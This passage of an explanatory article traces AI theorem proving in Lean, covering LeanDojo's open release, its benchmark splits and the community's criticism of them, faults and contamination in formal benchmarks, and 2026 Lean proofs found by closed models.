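Teams could have up to six members. In the translation track, they could use GPT-4 or another large model through its API, so they didn't need to train one. Each team could test its system up to 100 times on a public leaderboard but had only one submission to the private leaderboard that decided the prizes, which made it harder to win by adjusting a system to fit the test. Cash prizes ranged from $100 to $500, and the rules required the top three teams in each track to publish their training and testing code. The 2025 challenges drew more than 130 participants and 460 entries.

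But a competition can also steer people toward a poor measure of progress. The 2024 translation track scored formal statements and proofs partly on whether Lean accepted them and partly on how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer. Neither score measures whether a translation preserves the original's meaning. A translation that writes n ≥ 0 where the original has n > 0 will overlap almost perfectly with the correct answer but may state a different theorem, while a correct translation in another style may overlap very little. The track also used Lean 3, which Mathlib had stopped using the year before, so what entrants learned about the language was already going out of date.

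In 2026 the organizers addressed the problem of meaning more directly. In one of the four tracks, systems had to judge whether a formal statement matched the original, classify any error using 28 categories, find the faulty code and correct it. Another track used CSLib, an open Lean library for computer science, to test proofs about graphs, algorithms and computational complexity. A third covered physics problems with diagrams.

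In the remaining track, systems had to turn ordinary mathematics into a complete Lean proof, and were scored by the share of proofs that Lean accepted. Lean can accept a proof of a mistranslated theorem, so this score alone cannot detect mistranslation. It seems odd that the scoring left this out when another track was built around it.

### Talks to other audiences

Yang also spoke to Lean users who might never attend a machine-learning workshop. His 2023 talk for them compared older automatic provers with proof assistants. The NeurIPS audience had needed an introduction to theorem proving, whereas Lean users already knew what a tactic was but not necessarily how a language model could suggest one.

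On June 7, 2024, Yang gave a talk called "Towards an AI Mathematician" at a summer school in Montreal. The program's biography of Yang describes his work as building AI that can "understand and reason about mathematics," and calls Coq and Lean "formal environments." The organizers probably expected a broader audience than the Lean community.

He may also have spoken at Lean for the Curious Mathematician in 2023 (a school for mathematicians new to Lean) or at Lean Together in 2024 (a meeting of Lean's users and developers), but this is unconfirmed.

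## What did openness mean in practice, and has it held?

In *Releasing LeanDojo*, his June 2023 announcement on the Lean community's forum, Yang wrote, "We open-source everything." He believed that the release included the first open-source theorem provers based on large language models, and said that training one took a week on a single GPU. The LeanDojo paper had identified private code, private data and heavy computing requirements as problems, so the release had to address all three.

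### What LeanDojo released

A theorem-proving project has at least five parts that its developers can share or keep private:

- the data, meaning the proofs and proof states that a model learns from
- the trained model, which others can then run without paying to train it
- the code for training the model and searching for proofs
- the interface that sends tactics to the proof assistant and returns the new states
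- the benchmark, including the rule that separates training problems from test problems

Yang and colleagues released all five. The interface was probably the hardest to build. Before LeanDojo, researchers used LeanStep to extract data from Lean and lean-gym to run tactics in it. LeanDojo did both, and it wrongly rejected only 1.4% of correct proofs, far fewer than lean-gym. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it also reused some of lean-gym's code, so LeanDojo depended on an earlier open release.

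In the slides for the NeurIPS talk, Yang and colleagues compared LeanDojo with eight earlier systems. Their table shows whether each system's dataset, model, code and interaction tool are available, along with model size and computing time. LeanDojo needed 120 GPU hours, compared with 48,000 for an OpenAI system and 34,000 for HyperTree Proof Search.

In the slides, LeanDojo's prover, ReProver, scores about the same as the OpenAI system on miniF2F (26.5% against 25.9%). But the OpenAI score is for the system without reinforcement learning, and it is unclear whether the 48,000 hours also exclude it. ReProver's 120 hours exclude the compute used to pretrain ByT5, the small Google model it started from. ByT5 is free to download, so this matters little to someone who wants to repeat the work. Testing ReProver took two days on eight older GPUs, which was more GPU time than training it.

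### Two ways to divide 98,734 theorems

LeanDojo Benchmark contains 98,734 theorems and their human-written proofs, taken from 3,384 Mathlib files. Of these theorems, 94,734 are used for training, 2,000 for validation (checking the model during development) and 2,000 for the final test.

The obvious way to choose the test theorems is at random. The trouble is that people who write formal libraries often prove several very similar facts in a row. The LeanDojo paper's example comes from the quaternions, a four-dimensional extension of the complex numbers in which the order of multiplication matters. Every quaternion a has a conjugate, conj(a), and Mathlib includes these three lemmas:

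| Lemma | Statement |
|---|---|
| `conj_mul` | conj(a · b) = conj(b) · conj(a) |
| `conj_conj_mul` | conj(conj(a) · b) = conj(b) · a |
| `conj_mul_conj` | conj(a · conj(b)) = b · conj(a) |

To prove the second lemma, Lean first uses `conj_mul` to turn the left side into conj(b) · conj(conj(a)). It then uses `conj_conj`, the library fact that conjugating twice gives back the original number, to get conj(b) · a. The same two steps turn the left side of the third lemma into conj(conj(b)) · conj(a), and then b · conj(a). Both proofs are the same line of Lean, `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`. If a random split puts one lemma in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can prove the test lemma by copying that line.

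Yang and his co-authors therefore made a second split, `novel_premises`, in which every test proof must use at least one premise that no training proof uses. If `conj_conj_mul` is in the training set, `conj_mul_conj` can't be in the test set, because its proof uses no new premise.

Each system had one attempt and ten minutes per theorem:

| System | Random split | Novel premises |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy`, a Mathlib tactic without machine learning | 23.8% | 5.3% |
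| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

These figures come from the final paper, and those in the talk differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. Retrieval helped only a little on either split, perhaps because the retriever often missed relevant premises. On the random split, its first ten suggestions included only 38.4% of the premises that the human proofs used.

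GPT-4 did much worse than ReProver even though it may have seen some of the test proofs on GitHub. But ReProver had trained on tens of thousands of Mathlib proofs, while GPT-4 received no examples. The comparison shows that specialized training helped in 2023, but not how well GPT-4 could have done with better prompting.

### What Lean users objected to

Because the benchmark was public, Lean users could inspect it, and some soon found problems. Heather Macbeth found that the test set for the harder split drew on only 449 of about 3,000 files. It included nearly all of the folder on convex analysis and nothing from the folder on normed spaces. Yang agreed that the splitting rule could cluster theorems by subject. He also pointed out that easy proofs that used one automatic tactic and named no premise could only go into the training set.

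The second test also left out many easy theorems, which Jason Rute thought was a big reason it was so much harder. If he was right, the fall in ReProver's score from 51.2% to 26.3% exaggerates how much it had relied on memorized proofs.

Scott Morrison raised a more practical problem. The premise-selection demo worked for him, but it chose from eight premises written into the example, and he wanted suggestions from the whole library. He thought good premise selection combined with older automation was a much higher priority for Lean than anything based on language models. Yang replied that the infrastructure was still designed for machine-learning research rather than for people working in an editor. He said others could build their own infrastructure around the released models, which was true but left the work to users.

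Other critics questioned LeanDojo's claims to be first. Junyan Xu pointed out that Magnushammer had already combined premise retrieval with a prover based on a language model. Yang accepted that the wording could mislead and promised to change it. The final paper still calls ReProver the first retrieval-augmented language model for formal theorem proving, but explains that earlier systems gave the retrieved premises to a conventional prover instead of the language model.

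When Rute brought up an earlier workshop abstract on the same idea, Yang said it had too little detail for a fair comparison. Morrison found this "a bit self-serving," and Yang agreed that the abstract could be mentioned.

Rute also asked how much of the test material was in ReProver's pretraining data. Yang thought the risk of overlap was low because Google had assembled the data in 2020 from natural-language text, not code. He had not checked because his group lacked the disk space, but the dataset was public, so outsiders could check it themselves.

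### Leaks, faults and saturation

Publishing a benchmark also makes its answers more likely to end up in training data. In the 2024 version of their position paper, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Poesia and colleagues describe this contamination as difficult to measure or fully eliminate. They suggest generating fresh problems, or keeping a benchmark private and testing models on it through a secure system. Yang therefore accepted that some parts of a project could stay private. A private test protects the answers, but outsiders can't inspect its problems the way Macbeth did.

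Inspection matters because many formal problems are wrong. For *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they proved that something was wrong, such as a false theorem or contradictory assumptions. Half of these cases came from ProverBench, which declared statements as axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a model could "prove" such a statement by citing it. The totals count some faults more than once because several versions are copies or revisions of the same problems.

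Some errors come from Lean's conventions. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a translation can look right but mean something different from the original.

Faulty statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible as written. One prover then solved three of them and another solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals. On ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook exercises, many faulty statements were easier than the exercises they were meant to represent, and scores fell after other researchers repaired them.

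In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal and ordinary-language statements in the miniF2F benchmark disagreed for more than half of the problems, and that 16 problems were unprovable. They also tested systems that translate a problem into Lean and then prove it. One pair of models solved 77.5% of the original test problems when every proof that Lean accepted counted, but 49.2% when proofs of greatly simplified problems were excluded.

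Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 statements and released two new versions, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers still found eight proven faults in each.

miniF2F now has several competing versions, including Yang's Lean 4 translation. The checkers proved 13 faults in an early copy of Yang's version and six in a later one, so maintenance seems to have helped. But researchers often don't specify in their papers which version they used, which makes their scores hard to compare. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors state the exact Lean and Mathlib versions, ban axioms and run basic checks before release.

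MiniF2F also has little room left to measure progress. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by UCLA researchers, traces its scores from ReProver's 26.5% in June 2023 to Seed-Prover's 99.6% in July 2025. Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 test problems, but it used far more attempts and revision than ReProver's single run, so the rise reflects more computing as well as better models.

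By September 2026, several provers had also solved all 672 Lean problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, according to a leaderboard cited in *Numina Fuse* (2026).

The position paper had already pointed out that existing benchmarks stopped at proving fairly simple theorems, and it proposed harder ones built from the records of real formalization projects. Researchers have since made some, including SorryDB, which collects unfinished proofs from working Lean projects, and MathlibPR, which tests whether a contribution is ready to join Mathlib.

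The authors also wanted a fair comparison of existing provers but warned that it would take substantial effort. Proof assistants differ in how much they automate, so the same problem can be easier in Isabelle than in Lean, and results also depend on hardware and time limits.

### What lasted

The ideas and data tools from the original release have lasted better than the interface. When Morrison wished for more usable products, Yang replied that a student was already working on running the group's models inside Lean. That work became Lean Copilot. Yang told the forum that he had offered the project to several students, from undergraduate to doctoral level, and that only the most junior, Peiyang Song, was interested. Song also contributed to LeanDojo's full support for Lean 4, which arrived in August 2023.

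In the position paper, Yang and colleagues also report that mathematicians often see usability as the main obstacle to adopting tools, ahead of technical features. They call for engineering work, incentives to do it, and studies of how mathematicians use proof assistants. They also describe data as scarce, citing a collection of proofs from six formal languages that totaled only 500 megabytes. Their proposed remedies include translating textbooks and papers into formal mathematics, generating new theorems and proofs, and training one model on several proof assistants.

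*LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the earlier tools as separate research projects, which could become outdated and took real effort to maintain. LeanDojo ran into this problem three days after its release, when a user found that the basic example failed because a package it depended on had just changed.

LeanDojo-v2 combines data extraction, training, proof search and suggestions for users in one library. Anima Anandkumar worked on both versions, but Yang is not an author of the second. The new library still uses LeanDojo to extract data and can train ReProver's retriever, but it runs tactics with a different tool, Pantograph. Hsiang and colleagues list LeanDojo, Pantograph and Kimina Lean Server as popular interfaces, so researchers now have a choice that they lacked in 2023. LeanDojo-v2 can also get suggestions from a hosted model, which takes a few seconds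 to set up, compared with more than ten minutes for Lean Copilot, but makes the user dependent on a company's server.

Provers released in 2025 and 2026 are often open in a narrower sense than LeanDojo. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) looked at several strong provers that search for proofs step by step, including BFS-Prover-V2, whose larger model solved 86.1% of miniF2F. Their developers had released at most the trained models and the code to run them, not the training data or the full training process. The models also started from Qwen2.5, a general language model whose pretraining data is private, so outsiders can't check it for miniF2F problems.

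NanoProof is closer to what Yang promised in 2023. Kripner and Straka released its data, extraction tools, training code and model. With up to 16 attempts per problem, it solved 50.8% of miniF2F, well below the best systems, but it used about one-ninetieth of the computation HyperTree Proof Search needed. They argue that researchers need open systems to settle whether a small model with good search can compete with a large general model given the same amount of computation.

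*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites two other recent projects with "open" in their titles, Numina-Lean-Agent and Goedel-Code-Prover, which Yang co-authored. Numina-Lean-Agent gives a general coding agent access to Lean and search tools instead of training a special prover. To repeat the work, others therefore need access to the same underlying model as well as the agent's code.

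### Open proofs from closed models

In 2026, AI companies began to publish Lean proofs of major results without releasing the models that found them. On September 8, OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean repository on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The paper constructs a flow in which a smooth force pushes a fluid from rest and the fluid's speed becomes unbounded in finite time. Three days later the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, described the problem as "apparently" settled and said it would take its time over evaluation and credit. According to OpenAI figures reported by Jiang and colleagues, about 10,000 AI agents worked at once for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens of text. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

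Anyone with suitable hardware can download the repository and have Lean check the proof without trusting OpenAI or its model, although someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is an advantage over a closed prover's benchmark score in 2023, which outsiders mostly had to accept on trust.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the discovery, because the research model is internal. Jiang and colleagues distinguish between rebuilding a released proof, rerunning the process that found it, and working out the argument independently. OpenAI's release lets outsiders rebuild the proof and helps them work out the argument independently. To rerun the process, they would need the model, and probably also the prompts, the tools and a record of failed attempts. Even with all of that, few university groups could afford to run 10,000 agents.

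The missing record also makes it hard to judge how reliable these systems are. In October, OpenAI published a collection of 719 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by a common procedure with an unreleased model. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and chose which results to include, so the collection's size does not give a success rate. ReProver was far weaker, but Yang and his co-authors reported its result on a fixed set of 2,000 test theorems, including the 48.8% it failed to prove.
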